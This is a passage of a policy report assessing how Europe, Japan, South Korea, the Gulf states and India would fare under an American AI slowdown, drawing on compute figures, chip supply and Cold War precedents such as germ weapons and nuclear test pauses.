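Mistral's largest model, Large 4, has a trillion parameters and uses about 49 billion of them at a time. The company released a preview in autumn 2026 and the weights in late October. It trained the model on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, according to Gerke's *Large 4*. It trained Large 3, released in December 2025, on about 3,000 of Nvidia's older H200 chips, according to The Decoder's *Paris-based Mistral releases Large 3, a major new open-source AI model*.

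Mistral about tripled the computing power of its training cluster in less than a year, to the equivalent of about 9,500 H100s, since a Blackwell chip does roughly two and a half times as much work as an H100 or H200. Anthropic was using the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s at the end of 2025. Mistral's figure covers only its training cluster, while Anthropic's covers all its computing power, but that can't explain a difference of more than 100 to one.

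Mistral published its own test results with the preview:

- **Hacking.** Large 4 solved 18 of 19 challenges within 40 minutes. The runner-up, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, solved 16.
- **Office automation.** It succeeded at 59.9% of tasks, up from 6.3% for Mistral's previous model.
- **Programming.** It held its own against other open-weight models on two benchmarks, but the best OpenAI and Anthropic models were well ahead.

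Mistral chose these tests and avoided direct comparisons with American models. Its lead over GLM-5.2 is only two challenges, and even Zhipu's stronger GLM-5.3 is months behind the frontier in hacking. The results suggest that in autumn 2026 Mistral was close to some good Chinese open-weight models and clearly behind the American frontier. Since the best Chinese models were six to nine months behind by then, Mistral was probably at least that far behind too.

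Mistral is surprisingly close for a company with so few chips. It can study the methods and models that Chinese laboratories publish, so it probably benefits from following others' work, just as they do. If American and Chinese progress both slowed, Mistral would have less to learn from and would probably slow down too.

Mistral could soon have access to much more computing power. With Nvidia, the French public investment bank Bpifrance and the Emirati fund MGX, it is planning a data-centre campus at Fouju, south-east of Paris. According to Loupia, the targets are 240 MW by the end of 2027 and 700 MW before the end of 2029. If each chip needs a little over 2 kilowatts, including cooling, the first stage could run about 100,000 chips, more than 25 times as many as Mistral used to train Large 4. However, Mistral may have to share the chips with other customers, and environmental groups have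 brought six legal challenges against the project.

### The gigafactories, and Britain

The European Union wants to build up to seven "AI gigafactories", very large data centres where European companies and researchers could train and run models. The European Commission opened bidding on 30 July 2026. It hopes for €30 billion in total, with up to €10 billion from the EU and national governments, according to *EU launches tender for up to 7 AI gigafactories* (Avcioglu, 2026).

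| | Medium sites | Large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number | up to 4 | up to 3 |
| Advanced chips per site when complete | at least 75,000 | at least 100,000 |
| EU funding per site | up to €500 million | up to €1 billion |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 30 December 2026 |

The smallest version of the full plan would have 600,000 chips. If they were as fast as Blackwell chips, they would equal about 1.5 million H100s, only a quarter more than Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. That would still more than double the EU's AI compute (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*). But many users would have to share the chips, and the American companies will have grown by the time the sites open.

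Most of the public money is also uncertain. The EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion, and the rest depends on a long-term budget that member states have not yet agreed on, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). The first-stage grants listed in The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* add up to the same amount, so the committed money covers only the first stage. Agence Europe reports that a medium site needs only 25,000 chips at that stage, as many as Europe's most powerful public AI centre has now.

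Bids for the EU's AI gigafactories were originally due on 12 November. In its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), EuroHPC JU, the EU's supercomputing body, gave governments until February to finish budgeting for the medium sites. It later extended the deadline for the large ones too, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026) reports that the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, called the November delay very regrettable and hoped projects could start within a year. When the Commission first asked who was interested, she expected four or five proposals and received 77, so the problem is evidently not a lack of interest. If builders sign contracts during 2027 and take the full 18 months allowed,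 the first sites will open between mid-2028 and mid-2029.

France is one of the countries seeking a medium site. Its bidder, AION, is a consortium that includes the telecoms companies Iliad and Orange, the electricity company EDF and the computer maker Bull. AION wants to spread more than 1 GW over several data centres at a cost of about €10 billion, starting with 100 MW. Iliad has promised €4 billion if the bid succeeds, according to LeMagIT's *Gigafactories IA en Europe*. The French government plans to contribute €100 million to the gigafactories, according to Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories*. That is little for a project of this size, and most of the French effort depends on private investors.

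Britain is not among the 18 EU countries that have agreed to jointly buy computing time from the gigafactories, so it needs its own chips and sites. Data centres in London can wait seven to ten years for a grid connection, even longer than most in France, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Les opérateurs de datacenters font face à des délais de raccordement*. Britain has a more distinctive role in testing. Its AI Security Institute has access to the strongest American models, which gives British officials a close view of the most advanced AI, but that access depends on American cooperation.

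### Sovereign AI and the American campaign against it

A country with sovereign AI would own models, data centres or chips that no foreign government could cut off. European officials often use the term more loosely. France's AI minister, Anne Le Hénanff, called progress on French data centres a victory for digital sovereignty. Yet French companies hold only 9% of the power reserved for data centres in the country, according to Shift Project figures in Breizh-Info's *Centres de donnée Data centers* (2026). Amazon, Microsoft and Google are expected to operate 65% of Europe's data centres by 2028, according to a Commission report cited in Kloetzli's *Data centers en France* (2026). A data centre in France is subject to French law and uses French electricity, but a foreign owner can still decide what runs in it.

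AION has a stricter idea of sovereignty. Its members want Europeans to design, finance and operate the infrastructure, and Bull promises a mostly European supply chain, according to ChannelNews' *Scaleway embarque Ardian, Orange, EDF, Capgemini, Artefact et Bull dans son projet*. But Iliad's chief executive promised customers the best AI chips available, which for now means buying American ones. The Commission has accepted the same dependence by signing letters of intent with the American companies Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to supply the gigafactories.

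Europeans lost access to Anthropic's two newest models in June 2026, when the American ban on foreign users led the company to withdraw them. Christophe Grudler, a member of the European Parliament, said the United States had shown that it held "a real 'kill-switch' over essential technologies". Another member, Aura Salla, said Europe could not keep relying on "access that can be switched off overnight by a foreign government". The United States lifted the ban later that month.

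Secretary of State Marco Rubio responded with a cable to American diplomats on 16 July, described in The Straits Times' *Marco Rubio tells diplomats to play down talk of American tech*. He told them to deny that any "magic button" existed and to explain that pausing narrow uses of a powerful technology, or testing it for 30 days before release, was not a kill switch. He also told them to present American AI as the best available, to describe efforts to build rivals from scratch as a waste of time and money, and to oppose "digital sovereignty" rules, such as requirements to store data locally. He proposed that countries instead buy their infrastructure from American companies, saying that the companies would build it and the countries would own it.

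The offer covers part of what Europeans want. A government that bought its own Nvidia chips could keep running them after a dispute with Washington, at least until they needed replacing. But the June ban concerned models on American companies' servers, and owning a data centre in France would not have restored access to them. Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations sympathised with the safety reasons for the ban but thought the sales pitch would be difficult, because the administration so often uses tariffs and sanctions against its allies.

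In a slowdown, the US government might withhold models for everyone's safety and still leave European customers without them. If American officials gave allies no warning or say, many Europeans would probably treat the decision as another reason to build their own models.

### What an American slowdown would change in Europe

Europe depends on the United States most seriously for chips. The American company Equinix plans a campus in Bordeaux where the buildings should cost about €3 billion, and filling them with AI servers could cost another €12 billion. Much of Europe's spending on data centres will therefore go to American chipmakers. Europe also depends heavily on American cloud companies, but they could keep renting out their European data centres during a slowdown that restricted only frontier research.

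American capital matters less than the other two. Among the big investors in French data centres, SoftBank is Japanese, MGX is Emirati and Brookfield is Canadian. The electricity and land are European, and so is ASML. European companies can also run Mistral's models, or open-weight Chinese ones, on hardware they already own. All of these would still be available if American laboratories slowed down.

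Nvidia chips are in short supply, so if American companies expected a long slowdown and ordered fewer, European buyers could get more. They would still need the money to buy the chips and data centers with enough power to run them.

Even a strict American cap would leave Mistral far behind the leading American companies in computing power. Under the AI Futures Project's 5% limit, a company with as much compute as Anthropic had at the end of 2025 could use the equivalent of 60,000 H100s to make its models more capable. That is about six times the size of the cluster that trained Large 4. Mistral could catch up if the first stage at Fouju opens on time, Mistral gets a large share of its chips, and the American cap lasts into 2028 or later. China has far more chips than Mistral and would probably catch up first.

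Europe might also follow an American slowdown with its own rules. The EU already regulates makers of powerful general-purpose models under its AI Act, and according to *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026), it signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023. The Commission has promised that technology developed at the gigafactories will meet EU standards for safety, security and ethics. But these commitments cover how companies develop AI and don't limit how fast they do it. Grudler and Salla objected to a sudden loss of access, so they wouldn't necessarily oppose a limit that Europe had helped to set.

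Europe may accept some kinds of limits more readily than others. A ceiling on the most dangerous capabilities would have little effect on Mistral at first, because its models are still well below the frontier. A rule requiring every developer to give up the same share of its research compute would be much harder to accept, because Mistral has so little to begin with and would have to remain behind the leading developers. Amodei's plan for companies in democratic countries to agree on limits would have to account for this difference.

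Washington could make chip exports conditional on joining the slowdown. That would probably work better against Europe than against China, because Europe has neither China's domestic chip industry nor a large supply of smuggled chips. But it would confirm the fear that Rubio told his diplomats to dispel and give European governments more reason to pay for alternatives, even inferior ones.

Without that pressure, Europe would most likely continue at roughly its present speed. It has reason to go faster, but it can't quickly shorten the wait for grid connections or settle its budget. If a slowdown is meant to reduce danger, Mistral's open-weight releases are a more immediate concern than Europe taking the lead. Mistral's Large 4 refuses fewer security-related requests than closed frontier models do, and anyone can download it. Even if American companies delayed their own releases, people who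 wanted a capable hacking model could still use Large 4.

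## Japan, South Korea, India and the Gulf states

Japan, South Korea, India and the Gulf states would probably also keep developing AI during an American slowdown. Like the Europeans, they worry about depending on foreign companies. South Korea is the most open about wanting a frontier model, but none of them is likely to build one this decade without American or Chinese technology. A slowdown would still require cooperation from some of them, because Japanese and Korean companies supply materials, machines and memory that every large AI developer relies on, and the Gulf states can host very large data centres.

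### What Japan wants from AI

Japan passed a law in 2025 to promote AI research and use. It requires the government to keep a basic plan for AI and contains no fines, so it does little to slow AI development. Japan's Cabinet Office, in its *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), set the goal of making Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world." It also warned in the plan that Japan was behind even some countries with smaller economies and falling further behind every year, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* (2025). A draft of the plan set a target of 50% of the population using AI at first and 80% eventually, according to TRT World's *Japan unveils plan to boost AI use to 80 percent of population* (2025).

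Japan replaced its first basic AI plan within seven months because AI agents had improved so quickly. The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) focuses on two kinds of AI. "Vertical AI" serves a single field, such as shipbuilding or medical care, and learns from that field's data. "Physical AI" controls robots and other machines. The government wants 10 million AI-equipped robots at work in more than a dozen sectors by 2040, according to CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026). The reasons are mostly domestic: Japan has too few workers, too little investment and stagnant wages, all of which would remain if American laboratories slowed down.

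Security is the other motive. The planners want Japan to avoid "excessive dependence on any particular country or company" and to keep AI running in government, defence and critical infrastructure if a foreign supplier fails. Rather than make everything at home, officials would switch between several models and work with friendly countries. The plan also calls for "strategic indispensability", meaning that Japanese companies would become so important to the world's supply of chips and equipment that nobody could cut Japan off without seriously harming themselves.

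Japan's largest budget figures are a poor guide to spending over the next few years. In July the cabinet approved a strategy for ¥370 trillion (about $2.3 trillion) of public and private investment by fiscal 2040 (Li, 2026, *Japan loosens fiscal reins for JPY370 trillion AI, semiconductor strategy*). AI and chips account for ¥101.6 trillion of it (Yu, 2026, *Japan puts JPY101.6 trillion AI chip push at heart of JPY370 trillion*), and the Cabinet Office's breakdown gives about two thirds of that to chips. But these are projections, and much of the money would have to come from companies that haven't promised it. The economy ministry's request for fiscal 2027 is a better guide. It includes ¥1.43 trillion (about $9 billion) for physical AI, chip production and other purposes (Jiji Press, *Economy Ministry to Seek 7.7 T. Yen in FY 2027 Budget*).

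### Noetra's model for robots

Most of the public money for Japanese models goes to a project called FRONTia. Its main developer is Noetra, a new company founded by SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda, with 44 investors that include steelmakers, banks and robot manufacturers. Tom's Hardware reports that the project gets ¥387.3 billion (about $2.4 billion) in its first year and up to ¥1 trillion over five years, but that funding after the second year depends on annual reviews. The first year's funding is more than half the value of Japan's AI infrastructure market in 2025, according to the market research company IDC (2026). Even the full ¥1 trillion, though, is less than 1% of what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend in 2026.

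Noetra plans to start with a model for language and reasoning in the fiscal year that ends in March 2027. It wants a model that handles text, images, video and audio together by fiscal 2028, and one that understands physical surroundings by fiscal 2030. It is aiming for about a trillion parameters by the end of the decade, according to The Decoder's *Steel giants, automakers, and banks plan to build Japan's answer*. Mistral, a mid-sized French rival, released a model of that size in October 2026. Parameters are only a rough guide to ability, but the target suggests that Noetra is not racing for the frontier.

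The team is also small. At a workshop in July, Noetra's Yoshihisa Ijiri described plans for about 100 engineers and researchers in the first year, many of whom the company would have to train, according to an event report from the economy ministry's AI programme, GENIAC (2026). At the same event, ministry official Toshikazu Okuya said Japan hopes to have data from its own factories that others lack, including measurements of friction and touch. American laboratories can't collect such data from the internet, so this part of the project depends less on the leading developers than ordinary language models do.

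Noetra depends on the United States for chips. It will start with computers that Japanese providers already operate, then build a 140-megawatt data centre with 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips (NVIDIA, 2026). Construction should begin in April 2027 and operation in June 2028. IDC puts the site's theoretical performance at at least 30 times that of ABCI 3.0, a leading Japanese supercomputer. ABCI 3.0 has about 6,100 H200 chips, so the new site should equal at least 180,000 H100s. That is about 15% of the computing power Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, two and a half years before the site is due to open.

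The economy minister, Ryosei Akazawa, has said the project will be the core of Japan's physical AI ecosystem and help solve global social challenges, according to Verdict's *Nvidia and Noetra join Japan in launching national AI infrastructure*. In an interview with Okasaka for *Robot AI company Noetra is 'last chance' for Japan, CEO says*, Noetra's chief executive called the company the "last chance" for Japan as it tries to improve its domestic supply of key technologies. People who believe that are unlikely to stop developing AI because the United States does.

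SoftBank helps to lead Noetra, but it had also invested more than $30 billion in OpenAI by the end of 2025. If a US slowdown reduced OpenAI's value, SoftBank could have less to spend on data centres in Japan and France, even though the slowdown would give both countries more reason to want them.

### Rapidus

Japan is putting more public money into chip manufacturing than into AI models. Rapidus, a company founded in 2022, intends to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips, among the most advanced in the world, in fiscal 2027, according to IT之家's *消息称日本经产省将为支持Rapidus再编列1500亿日元预算* (2026). The economy ministry has decided to give Rapidus about ¥2.4 trillion for research and development. Three large banks plan to lend it about ¥2 trillion, and the ministry will guarantee around 80% of the loans, according to Jiji Press' *Industry Ministry to Invest Additional 150 B. Yen in Rapidus*. In October the ministry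 announced plans to raise the state's investment from ¥250 billion to ¥650 billion by fiscal 2029, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Invest 400 B. Yen More in Rapidus*. The research aid and state investment would total about three times the maximum that FRONTia can receive.

Japan will still depend on American technology even if Rapidus meets its schedule. The company developed its manufacturing process with IBM and prints its circuits with ASML's machines. It also needs someone to design an AI chip for it to make. The Tokyo company Preferred Networks designs AI chips as well as models, but Noetra, with the government's backing, has ordered Nvidia's chips.

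### How good Japanese models are

The Japanese product with the best published scores is Fugu, from the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI. In June 2026 Sakana reported 82.1% on a test of programming agents, slightly above Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and 73.7% on a test of software repairs, well below Mythos Preview's 80.3%. Fugu sends each task to whichever of several other companies' models suits it best, according to Business Standard's *Fugu vs GLM-5.2 vs Mythos*, so it isn't a frontier model itself. The Decoder's *Sakana claims its AI model router Fugu Ultra v1.1 now beats Fable* reports Sakana's claim that a later version beats Anthropic's Fable 5 without using it. Getting more out of existing models is an achievement, but Fugu can't work if those models become unavailable.

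Models trained in Japan are much further from the frontier. On 4 December Fujitsu announced a 35-billion-parameter model that averaged 56.5% across 26 tests, compared with 37.6% for a small open-weight model from Google, according to HeadTopics' *富士通、国産LLM「Kozuchi PHOTON 35B A3B」を開発し性能向上を公表*. Fujitsu did not publish the individual scores or compare its model with Google's best. A national research institute released three open models in September, the largest with about 33 billion parameters, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *国産LLM「LLM-jp-4.1」公開 商用可のApache 2.0で8B・32B・33Bの3モデル ツール呼び出しに対応*.

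Japanese companies do better when they specialise. Preferred Networks says its new translation model beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on average across four translation tests, and it charges only ¥14 per 100,000 characters (杨, 2026, *PFN 发布 PLaMo 3 Translate 31B 模型*). A company can win Japanese customers with a cheap, specialised model even if it is far behind the frontier in general ability.

Sakana built its earlier Namazu model by adapting models from Meta and DeepSeek. In October it announced Sawara, a general model that it will train from scratch, and said a small version should come out in spring 2027 (Sakana AI, 2026). It is also considering a larger version with several hundred billion parameters (HeadTopics, *Sakana AIが独自大規模言語モデル開発へ「Sawara」事前学習開始*). Sakana argues that laboratories use most of their compute for trial and error, so a small team that experiments more efficiently can compete.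 This efficiency may help it catch up with other small developers, but the frontier laboratories are also using AI to make their experiments more efficient, and they have far more chips to run them on.

Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, says Japan can't take access to American and Chinese models for granted in sensitive fields, according to Realtid's *Japans drag mot USA och Kina*. In July the company signed a research contract with the defence ministry on analysing information from different sources.

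### South Korea's two programmes

South Korea began a competition in June 2025 to build a national AI model. The target was at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). Entrants must train their models from scratch. In January the government dropped Naver, an early favourite, because it had adapted existing foreign models (The Korea Herald, *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea's sovereign AI project*). LG, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage remain, and the government expects to choose two finalists in February 2027.

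The South Korean start-up Motif scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index with its Motif 3 model in August, which put it tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026). Every Japanese model on the index therefore ranked below it. Kimi K3.1 Pro also scored 47 in November, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because Artificial Analysis changed its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* in the meantime. The South Korean government eliminated Motif from its AI model competition the same week that Motif posted its result. The ministry had also counted expert and user reviews, and the gaps between the four teams were small.

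The surviving teams are building bigger models. SK Telecom's latest has 688 billion parameters, up from 519 billion, and LG's co-head of AI research says small models can't close the gap with the global leaders (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*). Chip support in the competition is small by frontier standards, at about 1,000 Nvidia B200s, though the ministry plans to expand it.

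By October the government had concluded that this wasn't enough. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that it plans to spend 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) on a separate frontier programme from March 2027. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said Korea needed the programme to respond to cybersecurity threats and to solve problems people could not solve before. Officials had seen from Anthropic's Mythos how fast the frontier was moving. Critics at two Korean universities doubt that the country needs both programmes. One of them, Choi Kyoung-jin, says that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different" and wants the government to define what it means by a frontier model.

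South Korea has access to many more chips than the competition uses. In October 2025 Nvidia announced plans to supply more than 260,000 to the Korean government and to companies including Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver. Most were for those companies' factories, cars and cloud services, so the frontier programme would have to compete for them or buy its own.

### The Gulf states and India

The Gulf states mainly want to host other countries' AI. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a 1-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build and OpenAI and Oracle would operate. It would be part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus, with nearly seven times the capacity of all France's data centres in 2024. That November the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. G42's share is far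 fewer than the campus would need, so the timetable depends heavily on US approval.

The United Arab Emirates also develops models. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape* reports that a speaker from Artificial Analysis named it, along with France and South Korea, among the few places outside the United States and China with notable laboratories. But one of its best-known recent models, K2 Think, was adapted from Alibaba's Qwen, which would have disqualified it in the first round of the Korean competition.

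India's main aim is AI that works in Indian languages and costs little to use. The government approved a national mission in March 2024 with about $1.2 billion over five years, and by late 2025 it was offering researchers and start-ups cheap access to about 38,000 chips. In February 2026 the start-up Sarvam, which the mission supports, presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Nemotron coalition brings eight AI labs together* reports that Sarvam has also joined a group of companies developing open models with Nvidia on Nvidia's cloud. This gives India access to better models than it could build alone, but through an American company.

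| Programme | What it seeks | Size | Results by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, FRONTia | Models for robots and industry | Up to $6.2 billion over five years; 27,500 Rubin chips from 2028 | First model due by March 2027 |
| South Korea, national competition | General models close to the frontier | About 1,000 B200 chips, with more to come | Three teams left; Motif, now eliminated, ranked tenth in the world |
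| South Korea, frontier programme | A frontier model | $3.5 billion | Starts in March 2027 |
| United Arab Emirates | Mostly hosting, with some models of its own | 5-gigawatt campus planned | A notable laboratory, well behind the leaders |
| Saudi Arabia, Humain | Mostly hosting | American approval for up to 35,000 Blackwell chips in 2025 | Too early to judge |
| India, national mission | Local-language models | $1.2 billion over five years; about 38,000 chips | Sarvam's model with 105 billion parameters |

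### What American restraint would do to each

As in Europe, most programmes could continue during a slowdown that only limited research at American laboratories, and Nvidia chips might be easier to get. But the programmes need time as well as money and chips. If the United States slowed down throughout 2027, Noetra's data centre would still be under construction when the slowdown ended.

A longer slowdown would give Japan a better chance. Suppose an American company under the AI Futures Project's 5% cap started with as much compute as Anthropic had at the end of 2025. If its compute doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, 5% of it would equal about 1.9 million H100s by mid-2028, ten times as much as Noetra's whole site. If its compute doubled only once a year, perhaps because investors had lost interest, 5% of it would be a little under twice as much as Noetra's site. Noetra might then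 have comparable research compute, but it would still have a small team and a plan to build robots.

South Korea would probably benefit most from a slowdown. Its target of 95% of the frontier is hard to hit when the frontier moves every few weeks, and a slower American pace would make that target more realistic without any change in Seoul's policy. Korean developers would have fewer new American methods to learn from, which would make some of the progress harder. But Motif got into the top ten with little money and few chips, so Korean researchers can evidently do a good deal with what others have already published.

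Release delays would hurt Sakana more than a cap on research would. Fugu is only as good as the models it can call, and Sakana needs about two weeks to add a new one. If American companies held back their best models for an extra six months, Fugu would fall about six months behind those models unless comparable Chinese models were available. A ban on foreign users, like the one in June 2026, would be worse because it would remove models Fugu already relied on.

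In the Gulf, the effect would depend on who operates the data centres. An American law could bind OpenAI in Abu Dhabi as well as in Texas, so moving abroad would not by itself let an American laboratory escape it. But a company that expected years of limits might rent less space, and the owners would then look for other tenants, most obviously Chinese companies. The November rule on rented compute is supposed to prevent this. A slowdown would make that rule more important and probably harder to enforce, because the owners would have more empty space to fill.

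A US slowdown would affect India least. Farmers who need advice in Marathi or Tamil need a cheap model that works in their language, and slightly older open-weight models are good enough for that.

### The leverage of Japanese and Korean suppliers

The Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and the American company Micron makes nearly all the rest. Japan's position is less visible but at least as strong. Tokyo Electron makes most of the machines that coat wafers with photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical that chipmakers use to print circuits, and Japanese companies make most of the advanced photoresist itself. Lasertec makes the machines that check the patterns used in extreme ultraviolet printing. TSMC needs these Japanese machines and chemicals to make Nvidia's chips.

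Washington needs its allies' export controls to keep China from catching up during a slowdown. If American companies stopped selling chipmaking equipment to China, Chinese factories would buy more from Japan unless Tokyo blocked the sales. Japan added 23 kinds of equipment to its export controls in July 2023. The immersion lithography machines that China still imports come from the Dutch company ASML and from Nikon of Japan, so cutting them off would require both governments to act. Under Amodei's plan, which combines a slower American pace with tighter controls on China, Washington would be asking Tokyo and Seoul to give up sales for an American policy that they had little part in writing.

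That gives them something to bargain with. They could ask for guaranteed access to American models, a say in the pace Washington sets, or a share of any safety research the slowdown produces. A threat to stop supplying American companies would be much less believable, because Nvidia and TSMC are among these suppliers' most important customers and both countries depend on the United States for their defence.

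Japan has also seen how such threats can backfire. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime labour, it tightened controls on three chemicals that Korean chipmakers needed. Korean companies kept their factories running, found other suppliers for some of the chemicals and began making more of them at home. Japan lifted the controls in 2023. Advanced memory and Lasertec's machines would be far harder to replace, so a threat to withhold them would remain effective for longer, but customers would start working on substitutes immediately.

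### Reaching the frontier alone

If these countries could still buy Nvidia chips, South Korea would have the best chance. Its frontier programme starts in March 2027 and would need perhaps a year or two to train a large model, so the first serious result might come in 2028 or 2029. Samsung and SK could contribute money and memory chips. The programme would probably still be behind American laboratories, unless a long slowdown had stopped them from advancing. Japan would come later, because Noetra's larger site doesn't open until mid-2028 and the company won't try to build its most ambitious model until fiscal 2030.

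Without any American technology, the wait would be much longer. South Korea can make memory and, at Samsung, advanced processors, which Japan may soon make at Rapidus. The two countries also have most of the materials. But their factories use American machines for several steps, and their engineers design chips with American software. Japan and South Korea would have to replace both, develop an AI chip that could compete with Nvidia's, and persuade programmers to use it. China has been attempting this since 2022 with far more money and still isn't close. European suppliers would be more willing to sell to Japan and South Korea than to China, but the two countries would be unlikely to succeed before the mid-2030s, and only if they worked together.

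Chinese models would be a quicker alternative. Japanese and Emirati developers have already built on DeepSeek and Qwen, and anyone can do the same with Moonshot's latest open-weight model. If American companies withheld their models while Chinese companies kept publishing theirs, building on the Chinese models would be the cheapest way for all of these countries to stay within months of the frontier. It would also make them dependent on Beijing continuing to let Chinese companies give their models away.

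## What rivals did when one country held back before

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each held back a technology that rivals were also developing. After the United States gave up germ weapons, the Soviet Union secretly built far more. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped nuclear tests together for almost three years before the Soviet Union resumed them. When Congress cancelled the American supersonic airliner, Britain, France and the Soviet Union finished theirs and lost money. The outcomes depended on whether the rival had its own reasons to continue, whether others could detect cheating, whether the technology made money, and whether the rival needed the leading country's help.

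| | Germ weapons, from 1969 | Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1961 | Supersonic airliner, from 1971 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held back first | United States | Soviet Union | United States |
| Rivals' own reasons to continue | Strong | Strong | Strong, mostly prestige and jobs |
| Could others see cheating? | Hardly at all | In the air, yes; underground, not reliably | There was no agreement to break |
| Did the technology pay? | Doubtful | Yes, for weapons design | No |
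| Reliance on the leader | Heavy | Slight by then | Slight |
| What rivals did | Expanded in secret | Stopped too, until Moscow resumed | Carried on |

### Germ weapons after 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons. The United States destroyed its stocks in front of reporters and turned former weapons buildings over to cancer research. It gave up little that its generals wanted, since the country kept its nuclear weapons and officials doubted that germs were much use in war.

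Britain proposed a treaty to ban biological weapons everywhere in July 1969, a few months before Nixon's announcement. The Soviet Union opposed this until 1971, when it began to negotiate the wording with the United States. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, told Congress that the two countries removed a ban on research and a provision for on-site inspections from the British draft. At the end of 1971, a few months before the Biological Weapons Convention was signed, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. The programme eventually had 40 to 50 facilities, and some of its factories could have started making thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of being ordered to.

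Those dates suggest that Moscow saw an opportunity and took it. However, Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, traces the expansion mainly to Soviet concerns. The programme had begun in 1928, but by the late 1960s it was making so little progress that the military reportedly considered closing it. Two men helped to save it:

- **Yuri Ovchinnikov**, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted Soviet biology to catch up with Western genetic engineering. Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics for decades. Ovchinnikov knew that party leaders would pay for weapons more readily than for medicine, and he probably argued that the Pentagon would use the new techniques. A remark that may be apocryphal has him saying, "offer one weapon and you'll get full support."
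- **General Yefim Smirnov**, who ran the programme, had to win over colleagues who thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless. Zilinskas thinks Nixon's decision might have strengthened those colleagues' case. Smirnov probably replied that the Americans had only moved their work to companies and universities.

American restraint may therefore have helped the Soviet sceptics a little, but not enough for them to win. Soviet officials also had trouble believing that the United States had stopped. The heads of Soviet intelligence had probably seen evidence that the American biological weapons programme had ended, yet the KGB told weapons scientists that it continued. The blog post *Mysteries of the Soviet biological weapons program* (2012) says the Soviets were sure the Americans were cheating because the Soviets would have cheated in their place.

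Washington may have made this worse. The FBI and the US Army had been feeding Moscow false information about American weapons research since 1965. After Nixon's announcement, a double agent kept telling Moscow that the work continued in secret, until officials stopped these reports in mid-1971. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in a book that year that the deception might have led to a huge expansion of Soviet anthrax production. But Leitenberg told Congress in 2014 that it had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both could be true if Moscow decided to cheat for other reasons and then made more anthrax because of the false reports. The Soviet documents from the time are still secret, and the scientists who have talked to historians weren't senior enough to know why the leadership acted.

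The Soviet biological weapons programme drew heavily on American work even after the Americans had stopped. Leitenberg found that almost all of its research directions after 1972 could already be seen in the earlier American programme. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, one Soviet bomblet closely resembled a design that the US government had declassified. Western civilian biology also kept advancing. The Soviet Union could therefore use published American work to overtake the United States once it had stopped. But overtaking gained it little against the United States, because its delivery systems couldn't reach any American territory except Alaska, although Europe and China were in more danger.

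Something similar could happen in AI. Chinese researchers could cite American work to win government money, as Ovchinnikov did, and Chinese officials might suspect that American laboratories were still training models in secret. Chinese companies would keep the methods and data they already had.

An AI programme would be harder to hide, though. The Soviet Union hid its germ weapons programme behind a civilian drug industry, and the West learned little about its scale before a leading scientist defected in 1989. Training a frontier model takes many chips and a lot of electricity, and Chinese companies publish many of their models. The United States also abandoned germ weapons completely, partly because it thought they had little military value. Few people think that about AI, and most of the 2026 proposals would slow its development without ending it.

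### The nuclear test moratorium

The Soviet Union acted first on nuclear testing, saying on 31 March 1958 that it would stop if the United States and Britain did the same. The announcement put the US government under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents. All three countries hurried through more tests before pausing that autumn. The pause lasted almost three years and survived a change of American president, as McDonnell (2023) describes in *Working with the Adversary*.

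The pause limited both sides, because their engineers needed tests to find out whether new warhead designs worked. But both could keep building weapons they had already tested, so the pause didn't obviously favour either. Each could detect an explosion in the air from far away. Small underground tests were harder to identify because they could be mistaken for earthquakes, and the negotiators never agreed on how to check for them. Even in September 1961, American analysts couldn't rule out that the Soviet Union had tested in secret during the pause.

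The Soviet Union resumed testing that month. American intelligence agencies explained why in *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), a secret estimate that the State Department later published:

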